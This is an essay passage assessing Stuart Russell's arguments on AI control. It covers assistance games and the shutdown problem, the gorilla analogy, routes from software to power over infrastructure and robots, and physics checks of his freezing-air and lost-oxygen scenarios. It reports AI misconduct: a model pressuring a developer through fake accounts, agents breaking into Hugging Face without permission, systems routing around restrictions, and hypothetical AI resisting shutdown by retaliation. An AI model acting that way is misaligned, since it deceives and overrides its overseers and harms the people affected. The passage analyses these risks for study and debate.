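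Computation is another obstacle. Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) tackled a much larger one based on the video game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house out of blocks and an assistant helps without having seen the plan, which it has to guess from what the person builds or removes. There are about 10^400 possible plans, because each of 400 blocks can be made of any of ten materials.

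AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which uses a neural network to choose which future moves to explore. AssistanceZero's network also predicts what the person will do next and what they are trying to build, so the assistant can plan while unsure of the goal. AssistanceZero did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a trial with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

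This is good evidence that assistance games can work with more than a handful of possible goals, but much weaker evidence about control. The assistant has no off switch to disable and nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, and the worst it can do is put a block in the wrong place. Even with 10^400 possibilities, a house plan is also far simpler than a person's preferences about the whole future.

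Learning goals by watching people also has limits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases where the same action suits two different goals. Suppose a machine thinks it equally likely that Alice wants tea or that any hot drink will do. She puts the kettle on. Someone who wants tea would certainly do this, while someone who wants any hot drink would be just as likely to start the coffee machine. The machine's confidence that she wants tea rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and this evidence can't raise it further, however rational Alice is. The proposed solution is for people to choose actions partly for what they teach the machine, as in the paperclip example, and for machines to interpret those actions accordingly.

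Frontier models, the most capable ones available, often ask clarifying questions, but only because training rewarded this habit. They do no calculation like Rob's. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value, so theorems about machines that follow such a rule may not apply. Nobody has reported training a frontier model by solving an assistance game.

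### Whether a safe method exists

Russell thinks researchers could find a way to make superintelligence safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no available method. Yudkowsky formulated the problem of fully updated deference, and Soares led the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, which set out the shutdown problem that the off-switch game tries to solve. Soares and his co-authors had tried adjusting a machine's objective so that it would accept being switched off, but at best they could make it indifferent to whether it was switched off.

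*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mainly argues that developers can't choose what a trained AI ends up pursuing. If that is right, even a flawless assistance game wouldn't help, since nobody would know how to make a trained network play it. The book also argues that engineers usually learn from failures, but people might not survive the first failure of a superintelligence.

Russell agrees with more of this than his optimism suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that AI is heading in the wrong direction unless researchers "rip out everything we know about AI and start again". He is confident about machines built on a different foundation, and he doesn't claim that more training would turn today's models into such machines. He and his opponents disagree mainly about whether researchers could develop that foundation before somebody builds superhuman AI with current methods.

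The mathematical results so far don't settle whether such machines would stay controllable. Carey, Neth, and Garber and colleagues each found conditions under which a machine would stop deferring to people, but none of them proved that a safe design is impossible. Neth accepts the broad idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no method is available now, since no one has produced a design that works for superhuman AI. But Russell has the better case on whether one could exist, because he needs only one workable design, while they would have to rule out every design.

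Russell's October 2026 interview doesn't change his position. According to InternetUA's summary, he called a machine that knows exactly what people want unattainable, but the assistance game never required one. Rob is useful to Alice while still unsure whether she will like the hotel, and that uncertainty makes Rob easier to correct. The Information lists assistance games among the article's keywords, which suggests that he hasn't dropped the idea. He didn't say the method was ready, and his call for governments to certify models before release would make little sense if he thought companies already had it.

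Paul Christiano's estimate falls between those of the two camps. Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's November interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI. People would then have to judge whether the solution was sound, with help from machines they did not yet know how to control.

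## How greater ability could become power over infrastructure and robots

A machine that nobody can correct is a serious danger only if it can affect the world outside its computer. Russell thinks a superhuman machine could do so because of what he calls the gorilla problem. The fate of gorillas now depends on humans, who are more intelligent, and Russell asks whether humans can keep power over machines more intelligent than they are.

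### The gorilla problem as an argument

Russell explained the problem to The Diary Of A CEO in December 2025. The human line split from the gorilla line a few million years ago, and gorillas now have no say in whether they continue to exist. People could make them extinct "in a couple of weeks" if they chose to. Written out as an argument, this becomes:

1. Humans decide what happens to gorillas, and gorillas don't decide what happens to humans.
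2. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent.
3. Greater intelligence would give machines the same kind of power over humans.
4. Engineers may build machines much more intelligent than humans.
5. Those machines could then decide what happens to humans.

The word "could" in the last line is important because Russell doesn't believe that the more intelligent party always rules. In the same interview he said that people can build machines more intelligent than themselves whose only purpose is to further human interests. The Diary Of A CEO nevertheless advertises this part of the conversation as "The Most Intelligent Species Will Always Rule".

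The second step is true, but it leaves out a long delay. People with brains much like today's have existed for at least 100,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they did not threaten the survival of gorillas. Even today, an unarmed person alone with a gorilla is no threat to it. Humans became a threat once they had guns, chainsaws, mines and a population in the billions. Their intelligence made these possible, but building up the tools and knowledge took thousands of generations.

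The delay might be much shorter for machines. They start with most of what people have written down, and anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of the same model. But the copies would still need tools, and the gorilla problem doesn't explain how they would get them.

Russell's definition of intelligence, like his definition of power, makes this gap easy to miss. He told the podcast that intelligence is "the ability to bring about what you want in the world", which makes the third step close to true by definition. But a high score in mathematics or programming doesn't show that a machine is intelligent in this sense, because a brilliant program that isn't connected to anything can bring about very little.

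### Whether a more intelligent machine would want to dominate

Steven Pinker objects to the third step. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He describes intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Like Zador and LeCun, he attributes the human urge to compete to evolution, which machines haven't been through.

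Russell agrees with nearly all of this. Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence is more or less the orthogonality thesis, which Russell relies on in his reply to Brooks. They disagree about whether a machine must want to dominate in order to end up dominating. What happened to gorillas is a good reason to think it doesn't. Few people have ever wanted to rule gorillas or get rid of them, but people wanted farmland, timber, minerals and meat, and gorillas lived where these things were.

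Russell also considers consciousness irrelevant. He said on the podcast that his phone beats him at chess because it is better than he is "in that little world", not because it is conscious.

Pinker's second argument is a stronger objection to the gorilla problem. He thinks people treat intelligence as a magic potion that can achieve anything in a large enough dose. Knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, he says, and faster computing doesn't speed up those tests. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designed it. This limits how quickly a machine could gain power through new biology or engineering. The limit is much weaker in programming, where a machine can try an idea and see the result in seconds.

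People also have an advantage over gorillas apart from intelligence, because they design the AI that might surpass them. Gorillas couldn't choose what humans would care about, test early versions of them or stop their development, whereas OpenAI could withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra when it did badly in tests.

Russell accepts this difference. Soon after *Human Compatible* came out, Danny Fortson interviewed him for *The Times* and asked how a vastly superior machine could be content to keep working for people, who are the gorillas in the comparison. Russell said machines need not treat people as people have treated other species. His own proposal depends on machines behaving differently, because the assistance game lets the less intelligent side decide in advance what the more intelligent side will care about.

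Being able to design the machine helps people only if they use that ability well. If they give it the wrong objective, or train it without knowing what objective it has acquired, they will have built it without controlling what it pursues. They would then depend on the machine much as the mountain gorillas of central Africa depend on humans. The gorillas' number has risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to over a thousand because people decided to protect them, and they will continue to do well only as long as people want to protect them.

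### Russell's four disasters

In his December 2025 interview with Whitworth, Russell gave four examples of what a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might look like:

- a coordinated trading attack on financial markets that causes a global recession
- cyberattacks that bring down the world's communication systems
- a war or civil conflict that starts because somebody has manipulated people's opinions
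- a small engineered pandemic

Russell said that each of these events could kill thousands or millions of people, directly or through economic collapse, and cost between several hundred billion dollars and several trillion. They are milder than the human extinction he envisions, and one chief executive had told him that an event of this kind was the best case.

Russell also said that people could start these disasters by using AI as a tool, or that AI systems could start them on their own "as a form of retaliatory warning to humanity" if people tried to shut the systems down. On The Diary Of A CEO, he gave a pandemic as an example of something a person might cause by misusing AI, and a crash of the financial or communication systems as something an AI might cause itself.

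Which of these happens matters a great deal to his argument. If a person starts the disaster, the machine may have done exactly what its user asked, so the case is about misuse and has no bearing on whether people can control superhuman AI. If a machine starts it as a warning, it must already be resisting shutdown and have the means to do harm, and Russell has to argue for each of those separately. The four disasters are therefore reasons to regulate AI, and they illustrate the harm a loss of control might do, but they are not evidence that people would lose control.

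### From a program to a physical effect

A program without a body can still get physical work done by directing people or machines. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a powerful AI that exists only on computers but can order materials, give directions to people, and control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment. Russell makes the same point about people. He told the podcast that bricklayers and chefs work with their bodies but most people don't, and that a podcast host gets things done by talking.

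#### Money and markets

Money is the most general way to get other people to do things. A machine that could earn or steal money could rent computers, buy equipment and hire workers who did not know who was paying them.

People might also openly give an AI system control of money. In a January 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* ("It's time to get rid of the CEO"), Russell said that AI could soon replace even top managers. A system that ran a large company would control its budget, contracts and staff without having broken any rules. Whether this was dangerous would depend on how easily the board could overrule or remove it.

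An attack on markets is a cruder use of the same route. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated selling accidentally helped push the Dow Jones index of US shares down about 9 percent on the day, mostly within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss in roughly half an hour, and US regulators later tightened the rules that pause trading when prices move too fast. No recession followed, because no factory had closed and no bank had failed. To have the effect Russell describes, a trading attack would have to do lasting damage to banks or to confidence in them, which is possible but much harder than causing a brief crash.

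#### Persuasion

To show that an AI would not need a body to gain power, Russell cites Adolf Hitler, who "did it by producing language". Russell said on the podcast that an AI would have better access to people than Hitler had. It could send emails and texts to about three quarters of the world's population, in their own languages, and spend 24 hours a day on each person.

The last part is an exaggeration, at least for now. A rough calculation suggests that talking to three quarters of the population, about 6 billion people, all at once and at normal speaking speed would take about 40 times as much text as Google's AI systems were processing in October 2025. But a machine might need to persuade only a few people with the right keys or passwords. During a test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press one real developer to approve its code.

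Language models can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasiveness most also tended to make the models less accurate.

However, the participants lost nothing by changing their answer to a survey question, and getting someone to open a locked door is much harder. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who reject the idea that superintelligence is an imminent threat, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. But human fraudsters do this every day, so an AI that was no better at it could still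 do a lot of harm by running continuously.

In an older example, social media, Russell told Fortson that recommendation algorithms "don't understand anything about human psychology" but are powerful because they interact with billions of people for hours a day. If he is right, the algorithms get their influence from their reach, which companies gave them, and hardly at all from their intelligence. That makes them an awkward example for the gorilla problem, which attributes power to superior intelligence, but it also makes his third disaster more believable. In Myanmar, hatred of the Rohingya spread widely on Facebook before soldiers drove hundreds of thousands of them from their homes in 2017. The company later admitted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence.

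#### Attacks on networks

Russell told the podcast that AI could cause a "medium-sized catastrophe" by shutting down the systems that keep people alive, since so much now depends on the internet. Amodei gave a similar warning in September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), which reprints an Associated Press story, he said that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls. He thought this could cause billions of dollars in damage. The attack might reach power grids, water and transport.

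Attacks of this kind have already had physical effects. In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed around 8.5 million computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. An insurance analysis put the cost to the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. The low end of Russell's range, several hundred billion dollars, is more than 50 times that.

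These cases suggest that such a failure does far more harm if it lasts. In Ukraine and after the CrowdStrike update, nobody was trying to stop the repairs once they had begun. A capable attacker might keep interfering with repairs, and might hit many countries at once so that engineers couldn't help neighbouring countries. Systems that people can still run by hand would survive this best, and every company that removes its manual controls to save money makes such an attack easier.

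Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, doesn't take such scenarios seriously. He told the Associated Press that the arguments "just don't really hold water", called them science fiction, and said they help AI companies recruit a certain kind of employee. Even if he is right about recruitment, that isn't evidence about whether a power grid is safe.

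Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites a more detailed assessment, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which was published in February, before the summer's incidents. The report concluded that current AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. OpenAI's agents gained such access to some extent at Hugging Face in July, but they got into other computers, not robots or other moving machines.

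#### Biology

An engineered pandemic is the disaster for which a program would most need human help, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. RAND, a US research institute, examined such a scenario and, according to Claims Journal, still imagined people overseeing and carrying out the attack. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked requests from people for help with research that could have led to biological weapons. The immediate danger is therefore misuse, which is how Russell presented it on the podcast. A machine acting on its own initiative would need accomplices or a laboratory it could run remotely.

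### What Russell has said about robots

Popular accounts of Russell's views often feature robots, and he has long complained about it. He told Fortson that he refuses interviews unless the newspaper agrees not to print a picture of the Terminator. Fortson added that a recent review of Russell's book had appeared with one anyway.

Russell's clearest statement on AI and robots is mild. On The Diary Of A CEO, he said that a good part of human intelligence goes into managing the body, so "AGI systems should be able to operate robots successfully." This is a claim about what counts as general intelligence, and he doesn't seem to have predicted that AI would seize the world's robots. He immediately added that it is a misunderstanding to think an AI can't do anything without a robot body. If anything, he was telling listeners not to concentrate on robots.

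Russell expects robots to become extremely skilful. When the host, Steven Bartlett, mentioned Elon Musk's claim that humanoid robots would be ten times better than any surgeon, Russell replied "Quite possibly" and imagined robot hands a millimetre across that could work inside a patient. But he thinks the human shape is a "terrible design" because two-legged robots fall over, and would prefer something like a centaur, with four legs and two arms.

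His other objection to humanoid robots has more to do with control. People will start to treat a machine that looks human as a person, he said, with feelings and rights that it doesn't have. He sees this happening already with chatbots, whose users become attached and even let the chatbots "tell them what to do". Owners could find a robot with a face harder to switch off just because they felt sorry for it.

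#### Autonomous weapons

Separately from this argument, Russell has campaigned against autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision about each target. In 2015 he helped organise an open letter from AI researchers calling for a ban, and in 2017 he made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress.

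The danger in the film comes from the people who launch the drones. Russell told Fortson that such weapons could be worse than nuclear ones because "two guys in a truck" could release a million of them. The drones need no general intelligence and no objective of their own. He said that people could already build them, and that the Swiss defence department had made one to see whether it was possible. His interview with the Carnegie Council (2020) covered both these weapons and the redesign of AI systems, but a treaty banning the weapons would do nothing to bring about the redesign.

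The Week's *The god in the machine* describes a report, funded by the US State Department, which warns that swarms of drones and robots commanded by AGI could overwhelm military bases. The report also warns that a single instruction typed by a person might be enough to crash the North American power grid.

If armies own millions of armed machines that can act without a human decision, a superhuman AI that broke into their control systems would have physical force without having to build it. Russell's argument doesn't depend on this, but it gives people who accept his argument a reason to support the ban on such weapons too.

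### What robots can do today

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in the world's factories in 2024. Companies had installed 542,000 of them that year. Most of these robots are arms fixed in one place that repeat a programmed movement. Somebody who took control of a welding robot could ruin a lot of cars and might injure the people next to it, but the robot couldn't leave the building.

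Robots are becoming more flexible. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, for example, turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. The company built them by adapting Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. This partly supports Russell's view that general intelligence includes the ability to control robots, although the models needed extra training on robot movements to acquire it.

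A robot that works without people nearby has to be very reliable. If a robot packs a part correctly 96 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will get through 20 attempts in a row without a mistake only about 44 percent of the time (0.96^20). In a factory, a person can pick up whatever the robot drops. A robot keeping a power station running with no people around would need to be far more reliable, or very good at recovering from its own mistakes.

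The number of robots may be a tighter limit than their skill. A company can copy a better model onto every compatible robot overnight, but somebody has to manufacture each robot. Bartlett mentioned Musk's forecast of 10 billion humanoid robots and a target of a million a year by 2030. At that rate, making 10 billion would take 10,000 years. Production would have to grow enormously, probably with robots doing most of the building. Until then, anyone who worries about robots will have years of warning that they would not get with software.

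### Whether capability is power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that Russell and others who compare humans with gorillas ask the wrong question. *AI as Normal Technology* focuses instead on power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have no better brains than people who lived before farming, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. If capability and power are different, a machine can be very capable but have little power, and people can aim to keep it that way.

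Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies and governments already adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals, courts and banks often still use simple, decades-old statistical methods that people can check. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the classic stories of a machine that misunderstands its instructions leave out how it came to be put in charge. It would first have to prove itself in less important jobs, and a machine that took orders too literally would fail there.

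They want to limit power directly, with methods engineers use for other complicated systems. A program gets only the permissions its task requires, automatic cut-outs stop it if something goes wrong, and people monitor and audit what it does. None of these methods requires knowing the machine's objectives, which makes them attractive for language models, whose objectives nobody knows.

Nuclear weapons are the best example for the view that greater intelligence alone wouldn't give AI power over infrastructure. RAND's researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. A more intelligent model wouldn't change this by itself. According to Claims Journal, the researchers added that this could change if governments made AI part of the chain of decisions, or if AI got into these systems without permission.

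Their view is much less convincing for ordinary business software. Companies have given AI agents access to email, code and payments within a few years rather than 40. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), agents become more valuable as they get more access, so users want to grant more, although AI companies admit that every added permission raises the risk of unintended actions. Institutions are better at limiting deployment where an accident would be visible and somebody would be liable for it than where the benefit is immediate and the risk falls on strangers.

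A limit on permissions also works only if the machine complies with it or can't get round it. Axios quotes Anthropic's observation that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". The agents that broke into Hugging Face had access that nobody had given them. The break-in is the strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because capability became power against the wishes of the institution in charge. That power was small, however, since OpenAI could still stop the agents once its staff noticed.

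Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the third step of the gorilla argument isn't automatic. A machine gets power when people give it access or when it takes access, and people can do something about both. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions being careful, and Russell complains that the institutions building AI are in a race. Both sides could be right for a while, if banks and armies stay cautious longer than software companies do. Russell himself fears that people will gradually give machines permission to run their civilisation. In that case, the slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor would only make the handover take longer.

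### The people who keep the machines running

Humans do not need gorillas to survive, but AI systems depend completely on people. They run in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. People supply fuel to power stations and maintain them, repair power lines after storms, and replace cooling pumps that fail in the data centres.

Chips are even harder to make without people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. It relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the most advanced of which have over 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. An AI that killed or drove away these workers would have to run on the chips it already had, and more of them would fail every year. A superhuman machine with long-term goals would understand this, and would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working as long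 as it needed them.

An AI that wants to go on existing and depends on human workers is unlikely to end humanity suddenly, but that dependence is weaker protection against losing control. Rulers have always depended on farmers, who did not usually get to choose them. Most workers at a power station would keep working as long as they were paid. They could in principle refuse to serve a dangerous AI, but they would have to know what it was doing, agree that it was dangerous, and be willing to cut off the hospitals that use the same electricity.

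The protection also weakens as robots get better. A superhuman AI would need enough robots to mine, transport, repair and manufacture, including making more robots, but they wouldn't have to do everything else a person can. Today's factory robots do only a small part of the necessary work. Companies are developing robots to do the rest because it would be profitable, so an AI that could wait might not have to build any of them itself.

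## The atmosphere scenarios checked against physics

Two of Russell's scenarios would supposedly kill nearly everyone. In the heat scenario, a superintelligent machine draws the heat out of the atmosphere. In the ocean scenario, a machine assigned to repair the oceans uses up much of the oxygen in the air. But an AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive.

The heat scenario comes from the December 2025 interview. Whitworth first says that it is hard to predict exactly how an AI would end life on Earth. Russell then suggests that a superintelligent system might "control physics in ways that we just don't understand", and maybe suck the heat out of the atmosphere so that people would freeze to death in 20 minutes. The example illustrates how a more capable machine might do harm by a method no human has thought of.

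The ocean scenario is older and more specific. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines someone asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, which results from rising carbon dioxide. The machine develops a catalyst that makes the ocean and the air react very quickly. The reaction brings the ocean's acidity back to normal but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, "leaving us to asphyxiate slowly and painfully". Russell gave the same fraction when he retold the story in a 2022 interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, and added that death would apparently take several hours.

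The ocean scenario illustrates an incomplete objective, and the chemistry only makes the story vivid. Russell told the World Economic Forum that somebody who remembered to mention oxygen might still forget the fish, and after that the seaweed. In the book, the scenario appears next to a story about a machine that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives everyone on Earth tumours to test millions of drugs at once. He chose worthy goals so that readers wouldn't blame the disaster on a bad one, such as selling more advertising.

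### Cooling the air in 20 minutes

A few standard figures are enough to check the heat scenario roughly. Trenberth and Smith, in *The Mass of the Atmosphere*, worked out how much air there is from the pressure at the surface, which is the weight of the air above each square metre. The total is about 5.15 × 10^18 kg. Cooling one kilogram of air by one degree Celsius means removing about 1,005 joules. Russell didn't say how cold the air would get, so suppose that it cools by 50 degrees, which would take the average at the surface from about 15 °C to −35 °C. The heat to remove is

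5.15 × 10^18 × 1,005 × 50 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 joules

Twenty minutes is 1,200 seconds, so the machine would have to remove heat at a rate of

2.6 × 10^23 / 1,200 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 watts

The machine would need to move heat about 1,200 times as fast as the Earth intercepts energy from the Sun, which is about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. That is also about 11 million times the rate at which people use energy, which is about 600 exajoules a year, or 1.9 × 10^13 watts.

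Even switching off the Sun would cool the air far too slowly. The Earth loses about 240 watts per square metre to space, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts in total. If no sunlight replaced this heat and all of it came from the air, the air would cool by about 2 degrees a day and take 25 days to cool by 50. It would actually take longer, because the land and sea would keep warming the air. The top 3.5 metres of the ocean hold as much heat per degree as the whole atmosphere.

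Even a drop of 50 degrees wouldn't freeze most people in 20 minutes. More than 300,000 people in the Siberian city of Yakutsk live through temperatures around −35 °C every January, and a house takes hours to cool down. Cooling the air until it turned to liquid would kill everyone, but the machine would have to remove about eight times as much heat as in the calculation above.

The heat would also have to go somewhere. The oceans could absorb it, since 2.6 × 10^23 joules would warm them by only about a twentieth of a degree. But heat doesn't flow by itself from cold air into warmer water, so the machine would need something like a refrigerator. Even a perfect refrigerator would use about a tenth as much energy as the heat it moved, which here would require about a million times as much power as people use now. If the machine radiated the heat into space instead, a radiator the size of the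 Earth's surface would have to glow at about 1,400 °C.

A machine could save a lot of energy by cooling only the air around people. To cool the lowest 100 metres of air above a million square kilometres, very roughly the area of the world's towns and cities, in 20 minutes, it would have to remove heat at about 5 × 10^15 watts. That is more than 250 times the rate at which people use energy. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 25 times as much power as humanity uses. Someone would also have to install the equipment in every city without anyone objecting. No known process comes close to achieving either version in 20 minutes.

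### Losing a quarter of the oxygen

The ocean scenario includes a number, which makes it easier to check. Whether people can breathe depends mainly on the pressure of the oxygen in the air, and this falls with altitude as the air gets thinner. In the standard atmosphere, a model that aircraft engineers use, the pressure at a height of h metres is the pressure at sea level multiplied by

(1 − h/44,330)^5.26

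Oxygen makes up the same share of the air at all the heights where people live, so its pressure falls by the same factor. Setting the factor to 0.75 gives the height at which people already breathe a quarter less oxygen than at sea level, and other losses work the same way:

| Oxygen lost | Same oxygen pressure as at | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2,360 m | Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia |
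| Half | 5,500 m | Higher than any permanent settlement |
| Two thirds | 8,400 m | Not far below the summit of Everest |

Losing a quarter of the oxygen would therefore not suffocate most people, within several hours or later. Millions of people live in Addis Ababa, where the air is about this thin, and Bogotá is almost 300 metres higher. Airlines are allowed to let cabin air get about as thin, and passengers on many flights breathe it for longer than several hours.

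Some people would be in danger, especially those with heart or lung disease and those who already live at high altitude. In La Paz, 3,640 metres above sea level, the oxygen pressure would drop to what it is now at about 5,800 metres, and most of the population would probably have to leave. Fires would also burn poorly. In Russell's scenario, oxygen would fall from 21 percent of the air, its share even on a mountain, to below 17 percent, close to the level at which a candle goes out.

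Russell could correct the example by changing a quarter to two thirds, but a quarter of the oxygen is already an enormous amount, about 3 × 10^17 kg. Burning 12 tonnes of carbon uses 32 tonnes of oxygen, so removing that much oxygen by burning carbon would take about 110,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Generous estimates of all the fossil fuel in the ground, including deposits nobody could profitably extract, come to less than 15,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning carbon would also produce carbon dioxide, which acidifies the oceans.

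Russell's machine uses a catalyst instead. A catalyst speeds up a reaction that can already happen, but it can't reverse the reaction's direction. The scenario therefore requires a reaction between air and seawater that takes up oxygen, makes the water less acidic, and already tends to happen, but slowly.

Chemists have known for a century about a reaction that meets the first and last of these conditions. Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall wrote in their 1923 thermodynamics textbook that nitrogen, oxygen and water tend to form nitric acid. They warned that the right catalyst could let the oxygen in the air turn the oceans into dilute nitric acid, and they hoped no such catalyst would appear. But this reaction doesn't fit Russell's example, because it would make acidification far worse. If it used up a quarter of the oxygen, seawater would become about as acidic as vinegar.

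The reaction doesn't happen at any noticeable speed by itself, partly because nitrogen molecules are very hard to break apart. Rowell (2026) explains another reason in *The Oxygen Apocalypse*, which also keeps oxygen from reacting with most other things. An oxygen molecule has two outer electrons with the same spin, a quantum property that can point one of two ways. Most other molecules have only pairs of electrons with opposite spins, and quantum mechanics makes it hard for the two kinds of molecule to react directly. Rowell overstates this barrier by calling it "insuperable", since flames get round it, and so do the enzymes that let people use the oxygen they breathe. A new catalyst that did the same wouldn't break any law of physics.

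Volcanic rock is a more promising route because it neutralises acid as it dissolves and its iron takes up oxygen. But a machine would have to dissolve a layer of rock about 25 metres thick across the whole ocean floor to use up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen.

A machine with the objective of restoring the ocean's acidity would also have no reason to use up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. The oceans have absorbed roughly 180 billion tonnes of carbon from human emissions, in the form of carbon dioxide. A quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen contains about 600 times as many molecules as that carbon dioxide. Unless its method wasted oxygen on a huge scale, the machine would finish long before people in Addis Ababa noticed any change in the air.

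Russell's number is wrong and the reaction he describes is probably impossible, but his point that engineers can leave something vital out of an objective still holds. The cancer example makes the same point without relying on doubtful chemistry. In the book, Russell calls these world-ending scenarios "unsubtle" and moves on to gradual ones. In one of them, a machine that has to reduce energy use persuades people to have fewer children. That would take decades and require only a good understanding of human psychology.

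The heat scenario is harder to defend. It is meant to show what an unknown method could achieve, so it depends on whether any method could achieve it. Pinker's complaint that people treat intelligence as a magic potion applies more fairly to this example than to anything in Russell's essays.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell often tells a story about an expert who called nuclear power impossible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning at his London hotel. He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and frees more neutrons,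 which do the same to other nuclei.

Russell used the story in Scientific American in 2016 to answer people who think superintelligent AI will never happen. In *Human Compatible* he adds that Szilard secretly patented a nuclear reactor the following year, and that the problem had gone "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours". This exaggerates how much Szilard had solved, because he didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction and spent years looking for one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that uranium nuclei split in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later. Even so, that was only nine years after the leading expert had dismissed the idea.

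Russell concludes from the story that it is foolish to bet against human ingenuity when the future of humanity is at stake. He repeats this in IEEE Spectrum, again in reply to people who deny that superhuman AI is possible. The story works well as a reply to them because it shows that confident experts can be wrong about whether and how soon a breakthrough will come.

The Rutherford example gives much less support to the heat scenario. As Russell says, Rutherford knew that atomic nuclei held immense amounts of energy. He wrongly thought that nobody could find a practical way to release it. Szilard thought of a way that obeyed the laws of physics both men already accepted. Rutherford had no calculation, as there is for the heat scenario, showing that the process would need a million times more power than anybody had.

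Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible* opens with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when they say something is possible, and very probably wrong when they say it is impossible. The rule is a useful warning, but people remember the experts who were embarrassingly wrong and forget the others. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since.

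### Unknown technology and unknown physics

Russell's phrase about controlling physics in ways people don't understand could mean two things. The machine might invent technology that nobody has thought of but that works by known physical laws, as Szilard did. Or it might discover and use effects that those laws don't cover.

Yudkowsky has an example that includes both. He asks how someone in the tenth century would expect twentieth-century people to cool their houses. That person might suggest running a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and they wouldn't expect one to work even if they saw the plans, because they didn't know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure. Because air conditioners exist, this example illustrates unknown means better than the heat scenario does.

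An air conditioner moves heat outdoors rather than destroying it, and its motor adds some more. Someone who didn't understand the machine but knew that energy is conserved could still predict that the air outside would get warmer. Similarly, a person can know that a chess program will make only legal moves without being able to guess any of them. If people have the laws of physics right, they can know some limits on what a superintelligent machine could do, even if nobody can foresee what it will try.

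Physicists have sometimes been wrong about physical limits, and Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is a better precedent for Russell's argument than the Szilard example. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no energy source he knew of could have kept it hot for longer. His reasoning was sound, but the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and is powered by nuclear fusion, which had not yet been discovered. Kelvin had allowed for the possibility of "sources now unknown to us". In 1904, with Kelvin in the audience, Rutherford explained how radioactivity had undermined a similar calculation of the Earth's age.

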